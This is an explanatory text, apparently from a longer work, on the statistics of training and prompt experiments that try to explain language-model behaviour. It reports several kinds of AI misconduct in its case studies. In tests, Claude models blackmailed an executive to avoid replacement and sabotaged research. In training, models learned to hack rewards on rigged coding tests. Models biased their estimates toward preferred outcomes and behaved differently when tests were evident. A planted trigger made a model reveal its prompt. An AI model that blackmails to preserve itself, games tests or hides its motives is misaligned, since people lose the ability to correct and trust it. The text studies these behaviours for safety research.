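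Comparing a model's results on texts it was trained on with its results on other texts measures the whole effect of training only if training doesn't affect the results on the other texts. Statisticians call this condition no interference. Suppose that training on half of a benchmark raises accuracy by d + s on that half and by s on the other half, because part of what the model learns carries over. The difference between the two gains is d, which underestimates the effect on the trained half by s.

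Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues provide data on how large s can be in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on half of a benchmark's questions, either copied exactly or reworded with the same logic. The training data included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves.

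| Benchmark and training data | Gain on seen half (points) | Gain on unseen half (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), either kind | about 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| MBPP (short programs), exact copies | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| MBPP, reworded versions | 2 | 7 | −5 |

On MuSR, an analyst who compared seen with unseen questions would conclude that contamination had no effect, although it had raised the score by 20 points. The gain was probably not a general improvement in reasoning, since scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. For MuSR, though, Olmo scored near chance on the related benchmark, which may have been too hard to show an improvement. In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed in reworded questions at 4 per 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate.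 Three models still gained 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions they had not seen. Holding back part of a benchmark would not protect its score from this effect, or from the effect of training on the test task.

In the Hubble models, by contrast, planting some of a benchmark's questions mostly did not improve accuracy on the rest, and on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, accuracy on the unseen questions fell. For WinoGrande, s is therefore negative, and the comparison overstates the benefit of contamination. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test questions scattered through pretraining is too little to teach a task. Fine-tuning concentrates the model on the task, and in Spiesberger's experiments it also supplied the reasoning. Whether interference matters therefore seems to depend on the stage of training and the benchmark, and results from one setting do not reliably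 predict results in another.

The proposal to plant test items leaves out such spillover. Wei and colleagues treat it as part of generalisation and therefore as needing no correction. That makes sense if the aim is to know what the model can do, however it learned it. But by that standard, all 20 points Olmo gained on unseen MuSR questions would count as legitimate.

For memorisation, interference changes which effect the estimate measures. One text among hundreds of millions has almost no influence on the held-out texts, so the 0.4 in the invented example is a good estimate of the effect of training on a single text, averaged over the batch. Skipping the whole batch is a different intervention. If the batch caused 0.05 of the 0.2 rise on held-out texts, and its own texts shared in that general benefit, skipping it would have reduced the rise on its own texts by 0.45.

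Researchers can test for interference before a long training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk wanted to run ten experiments in one training run, on subjects such as memorisation, contamination and mathematical reasoning, which together changed 1.8% of the data. Combining them is valid if each experiment's outcome has the same distribution whether or not the other nine are present. They checked this by briefly training a saved checkpoint on the data for one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of the others as well. They found no significant influence of one experiment on another, although the test was unsuitable for one of the ten. The same procedure detected interference between benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

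A brief test could miss small influences that accumulate over a full run. Two results from the shared run are reassuring. It reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, and the resulting model's accuracy on other benchmark questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments.

### Access and the choice of outcome

Outsiders can rarely use these designs on the most widely used models. Difference-in-differences requires saved checkpoints and a record of which texts the model saw at each step. Even with Pythia, Lesci and colleagues had to leave out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the published data order. For the vocabulary study, they had to train their own models because developers seldom publish the subwords that narrowly missed the cutoff. Planting test items requires the developer's cooperation. The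 developers of Apertus, an openly published model, inserted texts to study memorisation, but Bordt and Pawelczyk note that most open training runs include no such experiments.

Even with better access, these designs would not work for every kind of behaviour. Each design needs an outcome that can be measured for small units, such as texts, subwords or test questions, because one run contains thousands of these and some can serve as controls for others. A model's rate of deception in test scenarios describes the whole model, so one run yields only one such rate at each checkpoint, with no untreated part of the model to compare it with.

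A comparison inside a single training run can work when the behaviour stays attached to a small unit, such as a trigger string. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, planted data taught the model to reveal its prompt when a certain string appeared, and prompts without the string served as the comparison. Dispositions such as deceptiveness worry people largely because they might not stay confined to any particular context. A developer might add stories in which AI systems lie to 50 fictional companies, chosen at random from a list of 100, and then test how honestly the model deals with all 100. If the stories make the model equally dishonest towards every company, the difference between the 50 in the stories and the other 50 is zero. To detect the effect, the developer would need a second model trained without the stories.

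## Experiments that change the training

In an ablation, researchers retrain a system with one component removed to learn what that component contributed. This is the most direct test of a training cause because it supplies a comparison model trained without the component. Researchers can use the same design to add a component or swap one for another.

The effect of removing training texts can be hard to isolate. If a developer deletes a tenth of the texts, they must either train the new model for less time or repeat the remaining texts more often, and the model's score reflects that change too. Replacing the deleted texts with unrelated ones keeps the amount of training constant, but the score also depends on the replacements.

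### Counting training runs instead of prompts

Suppose a company suspects that one of its reward signals encourages misconduct. It trains one model with the signal and one without it, and tests each on 1,000 prompts. The first misbehaves on 20% of them and the second on 13%. By the usual formula for sampling error, this 7-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it looks very unlikely to be due to chance.

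That calculation shows only that these two models differ. The company wants to know what the reward does, and part of the difference may come from the random seeds. Let σ be the standard deviation of the misconduct rate between runs of the same recipe with different seeds. If the company trains k models per recipe and tests each on n new prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√[(2σ² + p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) / k]

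where p₁ and p₂ are the two misconduct rates. The table assumes that σ is 4 points.

| Runs per recipe | Prompts per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

With one run per recipe, the 7-point difference is only 1.2 standard errors, and ten times as many prompts would hardly change that. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over five runs per recipe roughly halves the standard error. A company that trains each recipe only once also can't estimate σ from its own results.

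A permutation test doesn't require a formula. The analyst gives each run a single score and counts how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With three runs per recipe, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%, even if all three runs without the reward behave better than all three with it. With five runs per recipe, the smallest possible p-value is 0.8%.

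The size of σ depends on what the researcher measures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) pretrained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The seed determined the initial parameters and the order of the data. Benchmark accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, but individual answers were less so. Their agreement with the original run's answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

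Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and poor final accuracy. If a developer had happened to remove a component in one of those runs, the component would have looked essential.

Safety measures can vary noticeably even after a short fine-tuning run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for models fine-tuned five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. If the five scores are roughly normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 4 points, the same as in the invented example. Fine-tuning still made every model substantially more harmful than its base model, so a single run would have been enough to show that effect.

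Single runs are less reliable for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across seeds in only two of 12 open-source models. In a model where the effect varies with the seed, a single run could suggest either that the training causes misalignment or that it doesn't.

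### Why Claude models blackmailed

Anthropic used training experiments to investigate why its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests. It had published results for 16 models from several developers in 2025. In one scenario, the model manages email for a fictional company and is told to serve American interests. It learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it with a system that has different goals. The emails imply that honest persuasion would fail.

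Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of 100 trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%. The rates for the earlier Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were 86%, 87% and 65%. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

A longer technical post covers the experiments behind this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the original behaviour:

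1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless accidentally encouraged it.
2. It was an unwanted generalisation from other training, such as training for capabilities.
3. Safety training had gaps, so in situations it did not cover, Claude fell back on patterns learned in pretraining.

Anthropic now attributes the blackmail largely to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail scenario has the model act on its own through software tools. On this account, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Misconduct rose in a test that gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

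The explanations imply different effects of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. If post-training created the behaviour, blackmail should become more common as post-training proceeds. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, and the misconduct rate fell slightly, then levelled off early. This is evidence against the first explanation, but weaker evidence against the second, because the scaled-down version concentrated on alignment data and left out much of the capability training that might have been responsible.

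Most of the other experiments added training data and measured the result on "honeypots", scenarios that give a model an unethical way to reach its goal. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three honeypots that involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypots, keeping only responses that resist (30 million tokens) | 15% |
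| Honeypots, responses with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the responses | 19% |

For the second row, Claude generated responses to scenarios similar to the tests, and the researchers kept about 10,000 in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. For the third, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and deleted these instructions before training. These responses were more likely to discuss ethics and values. Claude resists temptation in both datasets, so Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more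 than the actions.

The extra instructions may have changed more than the reasons, though. Responses written under them could also be longer, consider more options or have a different tone. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the difference. A placebo dataset with equally long deliberation about topics such as costs and deadlines would show whether the ethical content was responsible.

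In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues report "the same improvement" from 3 million tokens of this data and call it 28 times more efficient. That ratio fits a comparison with the 85-million-token dataset, so they appear to mean the improvement to about 1%. To produce the data, Claude drafted and revised the users' questions, answered them, and rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have.

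The last two rows of the table are ablations of this procedure. Without revising the questions, misconduct was 2%, which was within the margin of error. Without rewriting the answers, it was 19%, nearly as high as with no added data. The format of the data, in which a user asks for advice, therefore has little effect by itself.

If each figure comes from one training run, and runs vary as much as in the invented example, the drop from 22% to 15% could easily be noise. The drop to 3% and the effect of omitting the rewriting would each be more than three standard errors.

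Models that scored low on the honeypots did not always behave well elsewhere. Training on the honeypot data did not improve results on a broader automated assessment, while training on the advice data did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test task creates the same problem for misconduct rates as for multiple-choice accuracy.

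Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations a model gets from pretraining. They trained base models on synthetic documents, which a language model writes to resemble ordinary pretraining data. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, so they can't be compared with the 22% average above. Larger sets worked better, up to about 350 million tokens, although the smaller sets were not random subsets of the larger ones.

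The benefit also persisted through reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, with and without the documents, and gave all four the same RL on harmlessness. The versions that started out better behaved remained better behaved than the others.

### A remedy is not proof of the original cause

Anthropic's public explanation went further than these experiments. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes a post on X in which the company said it believed the "original cause" was internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Two different effects are involved:

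effect of the remedy = B(suspected cause, remedy) − B(suspected cause, no remedy)

effect of the cause = B(suspected cause, no remedy) − B(no suspected cause, no remedy)

The experiment with stories measures how adding those stories changes the blackmail rate. Measuring the effect of the suspect text would require a Claude model that never read it, and adding stories does not produce one. If a badly designed reward had taught Claude to blackmail, stories about well-behaved AI systems could still have lowered the rate, and the experiment would have given the same result. This is easy to overlook when a remedy is the opposite of the suspected cause, because good stories then seem to cancel out bad ones.

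One experiment tests the third explanation more directly by partly filling the alleged gap. The researchers took RL environments built around ordinary chats and added descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed, and more varied system prompts. Honeypot scores then improved faster, by a "small but significant" amount. This supports the idea that the narrowness of safety training mattered. However, the experiment changed the system prompts and the tools together, and the small effect leaves room for other causes.

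The second explanation needs a different test, in which the developer repeats the training without the suspected capability environments. Kutasov and colleagues mention this kind of ablation as a simple way to check a suspected environment, but their argument about blackmail relies mainly on improvements from added data. Those improvements, and the fact that harmlessness training did not undo them, make the third explanation plausible, but they don't rule out a contribution from capability training.

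The fall from 96% to zero across released models is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic changed many other things between those versions. Kutasov and colleagues mention more routine improvements to the data, environments and rewards. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were also trained on scenarios that resemble the test, and newer models' training data may include descriptions of the test itself. Such descriptions can't have affected the experiments, because the models they used finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario. However, the experiments mostly used small datasets and supervised fine-tuning rather than a full production pipeline.

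A company that only wants to stop the blackmail may not need to know what caused it, but the cause matters for predicting whether the behaviour will return. If capability training contributed, new capability environments could bring it back in a form that the added stories do not prevent.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Other researchers have varied the suspected cause. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The first model received ordinary text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and drew replacements from the remaining text. The third received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth received the same mix but with AI systems behaving well.

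The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The researchers based the synthetic documents on questions drawn from articles and held back those drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effects would generalise. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
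| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, so such discussion seems to influence how a model expects an AI assistant to act. This supports Anthropic's hypothesis in a way that adding good stories can't. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the result doesn't show the effect of stories about evil AI alone. Adding text about misaligned AI tests this more specifically, and it raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook ones.

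A model that chose at random would score 50% on this test. The rates of 45% and 51% are close to chance, so calling them a tendency towards misconduct may overstate what the models had learned. The rates of 9% and 6% are much clearer evidence of a preference, in this case for the aligned option.

Training each model took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs. Their error bars show variation between eight wordings of the prompts. They argue that training is fairly stable across seeds and cite *PolyPythias*, but its evidence for stability comes mainly from benchmark accuracy and much smaller models. If the standard deviation between seeds, σ, is 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 5.7 points even if the test has no sampling error. The 6-point increase could then be due to chance, but the 36-point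 decrease almost certainly could not.

After post-training, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, misaligned choices fell to 34% for the ordinary model and stayed at 9% for the one trained on extra aligned text. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. When they added the misaligned text only late in training, some of the harm survived post-training. The same text can therefore help or harm, depending on its timing and the training that follows.

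It is also uncertain how long the benefit of good text lasts. Tice and colleagues did not test RL for reasoning, which developers now use widely. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. Anthropic's documents kept their advantage through RL, but that RL targeted harmlessness, so it was unlikely to work against them.

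### Reward hacking and the meaning a model gives it

In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to do this in RL could become broadly misaligned, and that describing the hacks during training as acceptable largely prevented the misalignment. To replicate this, Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code.

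The control was the same model trained on a version of the training in which the hacks did not work. Models that learned to hack had a higher misalignment score than the control. The score was the average of ten measures, including willingness to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and willingness to frame a colleague.

A further condition used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were similar to those of models that had never learned to. If hacking alone were enough to cause the broader misalignment, both groups of models that hacked should have shown it. The result suggests that the effect depends on what the hacking implies about the kind of AI the model is supposed to be.

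A model that scores low after inoculation may still have learned something bad. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, applied the technique to models fine-tuned on insecure code. These models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought out the misaligned behaviour. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found that prompts that elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards. This fits the idea that training changes the model less when the prompt already elicits the behaviour.

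The technique may not work everywhere. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny mainly tested whether synthetic documents could replace the prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then ran the same RL. Before the RL, the model expressed the intended view when questioned directly, in debates and when judging examples of hacking. After the RL, it was more misaligned than the models that had received no documents.

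The error bars in the main chart are based on pooled test results, which could understate the variation between runs, so the analysis also gives each training run a single score and treats the run as the unit. The five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The ranges do not overlap, and a permutation test gives p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs. A comparison of only one run from each group could have shown a difference as small as about 0.01 or as large as about 0.30.

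The documents also made the model learn to hack sooner, which might have given it more training on hacking. Jose and Stastny argue that this doesn't explain the difference in misalignment. Their RL method learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so the model learns almost nothing more once it hacks on every attempt. Misalignment stayed flat after that point. Part of the final difference existed before RL, because the documents had already raised the score on the blackmail test. Without that test, the comparison still gives p = 0.016.

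In a separate experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, did steer what the model learned from RL. The model gave consequentialist reasons more often after training on the documents and then RL, but neither had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny propose that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. The two sets of documents also differed in subject and size, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not identified what explains the different results.

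A developer can draw only limited conclusions from a model's stated views. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that answered questions about the constitution well also blackmailed less, and took this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution. Jose and Stastny's model also appeared to have absorbed its documents, but became more misaligned after further training.

Effects can also reverse between training environments. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with three seeds each, to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users preferred harmful encouragement or flattery. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a therapist (rank correlation with size of −0.84) but more when acting as a general chatbot giving advice (+0.81). The researchers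 changed one feature of the environments at a time and traced the reversal to features such as the assigned role and how openly the prompt signalled that a user was susceptible. An ablation on a small model in one environment may therefore predict the wrong direction of effect for a larger model in another.

### Finding effects that nobody planned to measure

An ablation estimates a component's effect only on the outcomes that the researchers measure. Data that stops blackmail might also make a model more preachy or less willing to criticise a user's plan, and a blackmail test would not detect this. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a method to search for such changes. It compares a model before and after a known intervention:

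1. Group a large set of prompts by topic and collect both models' responses to each prompt.
2. For each topic, show a language model about 20 pairs of responses and have it describe a difference between the two models in words.
3. Give the description to another language model, which scores new responses by how well they match each side of it, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Keep the description if the scores separate the two models, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

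The third step is essential because a language model can almost always describe some difference between two sets of texts. Testing the description on new responses shows whether it holds beyond the examples that suggested it. The correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

To check the method, the researchers prompted a model to adopt one of 36 known personas, then searched for the change with prompts about the other 35. They repeated this four times for each persona. In every run, at least one topic produced a description that matched the hidden persona, and on average 65% of topics did.

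Many of the other descriptions also passed the statistical test. They distinguished a response with the persona from one without it 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the correct descriptions. Pope and colleagues say that these descriptions usually captured related but less specific traits. Passing the test therefore shows that the two models differ in a way that the description helps to detect, but the description may not name the right trait.

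When the researchers applied the method to real interventions, the number of differences depended on the type of change. On one set of prompts, 108 of 135 descriptions passed for a model trained on a large collection of another model's reasoning. About 41 of 135 passed for a model in which researchers had edited specific facts, so even this narrower intervention seems to have had effects well beyond its target.

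The sample size in these tests is the number of responses, not the number of training runs. A difference that passes the test is probably a real difference between the two models, but it could be due to the random seed of one run. To attribute it to the training data, a developer would have to retrain with other seeds and see whether it reappears. A placebo model fine-tuned on unrelated text would then show whether the change depends on the content of the data or would result from any fine-tuning.

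## Experiments that change the input

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can experiment on its input, without the money and access to the developer's data that retraining requires. In a counterfactual test, a researcher changes one feature of the prompt or scenario, runs both versions many times on the same model, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. The model responds to each version with no memory of the other.

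The difference between the rates estimates the effect of that feature on that version in that scenario. As with the GPT-4 prompts, it doesn't show which part of training made the model respond this way.

### Comparing an effect across two versions

Let B(M, 1) be the misconduct rate of version M when the prompt contains the feature, and B(M, 0) the rate when it doesn't. The effect of the feature on M is

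E(M) = B(M, 1) − B(M, 0)

A feature can have a large effect on both versions and still not help to explain why they differ. If E(M) is the same for the old and the new version, the rate changes by the same amount between versions with or without the feature. Explaining the change therefore requires measuring the difference between the two effects, E(M₂) − E(M₁).

Suppose a company tests two versions of a model in scenarios with cues that reveal the test, such as an obviously fictional customer. It then removes the cues and tests both versions again.

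| Scenario | Old version | New version | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With test cues | 10% | 2% | −8 |
| Without test cues | 12% | 9% | −3 |
| Effect of the cues (points) | −2 | −7 | −5 |

Five of the eight points of apparent improvement depend on the cues. If real customers' tasks contain no such cues, 9% is a better forecast of the new version's misconduct than 2%. The table doesn't show why the cues came to matter more. The new version may recognise tests more often, or it may recognise them equally often and behave more carefully when it does.

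The happy-number results for GPT-4 have the same form, since the instruction to think step by step helped the March version far more than the June version.

A difference between two effects is harder to measure than either version's rate, because it combines the sampling error of four rates. With 100 trials for each rate in the table, the 8-point fall would be 2.4 standard errors from zero, but the 5-point difference would be 0.9. The company would need about 460 trials per rate for the 5-point difference to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 66 for the 8-point fall.

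The answer can also depend on whether the effects are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If misconduct without the cues had fallen from 40% to 32%, the drop would again be 8 points and the difference between the effects would be zero. But misconduct would have fallen by four fifths with the cues and by only one fifth without them. An analyst should report all four rates so that readers can make either comparison.

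### Changing the AI's name

Kutasov and colleagues used a counterfactual test to support their account of Claude's misconduct. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, they changed only the name given to the AI. The model behaved significantly worse under other, randomly chosen names, though its misconduct under the name Claude was still "quite high".

They interpreted this to mean that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that another name partly detached the model from that character. The result is evidence against one of their three explanations, that the training meant to make Claude harmless had taught it to misbehave. If it had, misconduct should have been more common under the name used in that training, but it was less common. The test is less useful for separating the other two explanations, because the result would look the same if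 capability training had taught the misconduct under any name and safety training had discouraged it mainly under the name Claude, which might be what happened.

Changing the AI's name may also change what kind of text the scenario appears to be. A story about an AI with an unfamiliar name might read more like fiction, and a scenario about Claude might look more like one of Anthropic's tests. Using several randomly chosen names guards against the associations of any one name, but not against a difference between "Claude" and all other names.

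The test covers one version, so it can't show how much of the later improvement depends on the name. That would require making the same name change in a newer model. In a related comparison, Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about Claude's constitution gave different answers about values when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the newer model may also not fully identify with the character, although this test measured answers about beliefs rather than misconduct.

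### Replacing words with placeholders

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) changed the wording of questions to test whether language models reason about causes or rely on familiar associations. They used CLadder, a benchmark of yes/no questions that supplies the probabilities needed for each answer. They replaced "smoking" with X₁ and "cancer" with X₂ and left the numbers unchanged. A model that worked only from the numbers should do equally well on both versions.

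Five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 questions of each of three types. Observational questions are about patterns in data, interventional questions about what happens if somebody changes something, and counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

| Question type | Original accuracy | With placeholders | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
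| Observational | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

All five models lost accuracy on the interventional questions. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average, although one of them improved slightly.

Yu and Zhou argue that a general increase in difficulty should have lowered all three scores, so the absence of a gap on observational questions rules it out. But the models scored about 51% on the original observational questions, which is close to chance, so greater difficulty could hardly have lowered that score. A second check, on CLadder questions that use invented words, has the same problem. The mean interventional gap there was about zero, but two of the models gave the same answer to all or nearly all of these questions, and the other three scored near chance.

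The placeholders also damaged some questions. One asked whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring. After the edit, the premises still mentioned people who "drink coffee", but the question asked whether "X₂ coffee" increases the chance. In another, as printed, freckles are X₃ in the premises and X₂ in the question, which makes the question unanswerable. Yu and Zhou chose these examples for their large drops in confidence, so the examples may not be typical. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that the edit sometimes produces awkward grammar but don't think this explains the main result.

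Two other findings support this view. The poor scores on invented words came from questions that the edit had not touched, so damaged grammar can't explain them. The gap also varied by subject, from 21.3 points for questions about vaccines to −8.8 for those about water. Models have probably learned more associations with vaccines, though the edit may also have damaged questions on some subjects more than others.

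On two other benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, the gaps were larger, at 27.0 and 11.1 points for the smaller models. These benchmarks don't come with a list of variables, so the edit replaced every noun. The questions test common sense, and answering them can require knowing what the nouns refer to, so even a person who understood causation perfectly would probably do worse after the edit.

The gap between two conditions can shrink without the models improving. A prompt that led the five models through the causal reasoning step by step reduced the mean interventional gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but it did so because accuracy fell more on the original questions (from 62.6% to 57.2%) than on the versions with placeholders (from 55.6% to 53.4%).

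### What else an edit changes

Any edit to a prompt changes its wording as well as the feature under test, and models can react to small changes in wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each edited description of a medical case with a placebo control, a paraphrase that changes a similar number of tokens but leaves the feature alone. Compared with these paraphrases, changing gender had no detectable effect. The paraphrases matched the size of the gender edits in 98% of cases, so a mismatch in size is unlikely to explain the result.

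Researchers can also write two prompts that differ only in which answer has the better consequence. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. One prompt described a bet in which an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and an estimate below it would send money to a bad one. The other prompt swapped the causes. Both prompts contain the bet and the same threshold, so neither the mention of money nor anchoring on the threshold can explain a difference in the estimates.

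The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet should land on the good side half the time. The most biased models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58%. The design shows that the direction of the bet affects the estimates, but attributing this effect to a moral value requires a further inference. The bias was at or near its highest when the only stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

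Researchers can also check an edit by looking at whether it changed what they intended. *Why did my model do that?*, by Aditya and Gerson, studied Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where it had to improve a company's email to investors. A legal document revealed that the company's main customer used its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing. Replacing the document with harmless content reduced the rate to zero.

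They then removed the ethical problem by having the product track vehicles instead of people, and whistleblowing fell 30 points to 35%. In tests that also required the model to justify its changes to the email, the same edit reduced the share of justifications that mentioned ethics from 84% to 26%. The edit evidently removed most, but not all, of the ethical concern, so the 30-point drop may understate how much that concern influences whistleblowing.

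An edit can also make a scenario less believable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in misconduct scenarios and found that their awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. This could complicate some of Aditya and Gerson's results. Whistleblowing ranged from 88% when the email went to the company's board to 11% when it went to landlords. They conclude that the model was protecting recipients with a financial stake. That's reasonable, but a funding pitch to a landlord is also an odd task, which may have affected the model's behaviour.

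### Effects that depend on the rest of the scenario

The effect of one feature can depend on which others are present. Aditya and Gerson changed the customer's location from Myanmar to Sweden in three versions of the scenario.

| Form of the scenario | Whistleblowing, Myanmar | Whistleblowing, Sweden | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 59% | −6 |
| Several other concerns removed | 18% | 13% | −5 |
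| Signs of misrepresentation removed too | 19% | 3% | −16 |

The country had no significant effect in the original scenario. Aditya and Gerson suggest that it mattered only when the model had few other reasons to whistleblow. A researcher who changed one feature at a time would have missed this effect.

This conclusion is less certain than the 16-point drop. Each rate seems to come from about 100 runs, based on the number of whistleblowing runs in the original scenario. If so, the 11-point difference between the last two effects has a standard error of nearly 7 points and could be due to chance.

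Effects also vary between scenarios that seem to test the same thing. In a scenario about displacing people for new infrastructure, adding a general statement that the company's operations were lawful reduced whistleblowing from 62% to 33%. In a scenario about marketing nicotine to young adults, statements about legality reduced it by at most 9 percentage points. Aditya and Gerson could not fully explain the difference. As with test questions, a general claim about how legality affects the model would need evidence from many scenarios rather than more runs of one.

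### Why a stated reason is not a test

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and evaluators often look there for an explanation. But the reasoning is part of the output and may leave out what influenced the answer. In the giraffe task, Claude's reasoning often contained assurances that the estimate was honest and ignored the bet. It also contained repeated revisions that ended on the good side of the threshold. Comparing the two forms of the prompt let Betley and colleagues show that many such answers were biased, but not which ones, because any single estimate could also have occurred without the bet. The reasoning of Qwen and Gemini models was more open and often included the aim of triggering the good donation.

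Stated reasons can also be accurate but misrepresent how much each one matters. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in every whistleblowing run and ethics in 84% of them. Yet telling the model that investors faced no risk reduced whistleblowing by only 11 points, about a third of the effect of removing the ethical problem. The stated reasons also depended on the form of the question. When Aditya and Gerson asked the model to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first.

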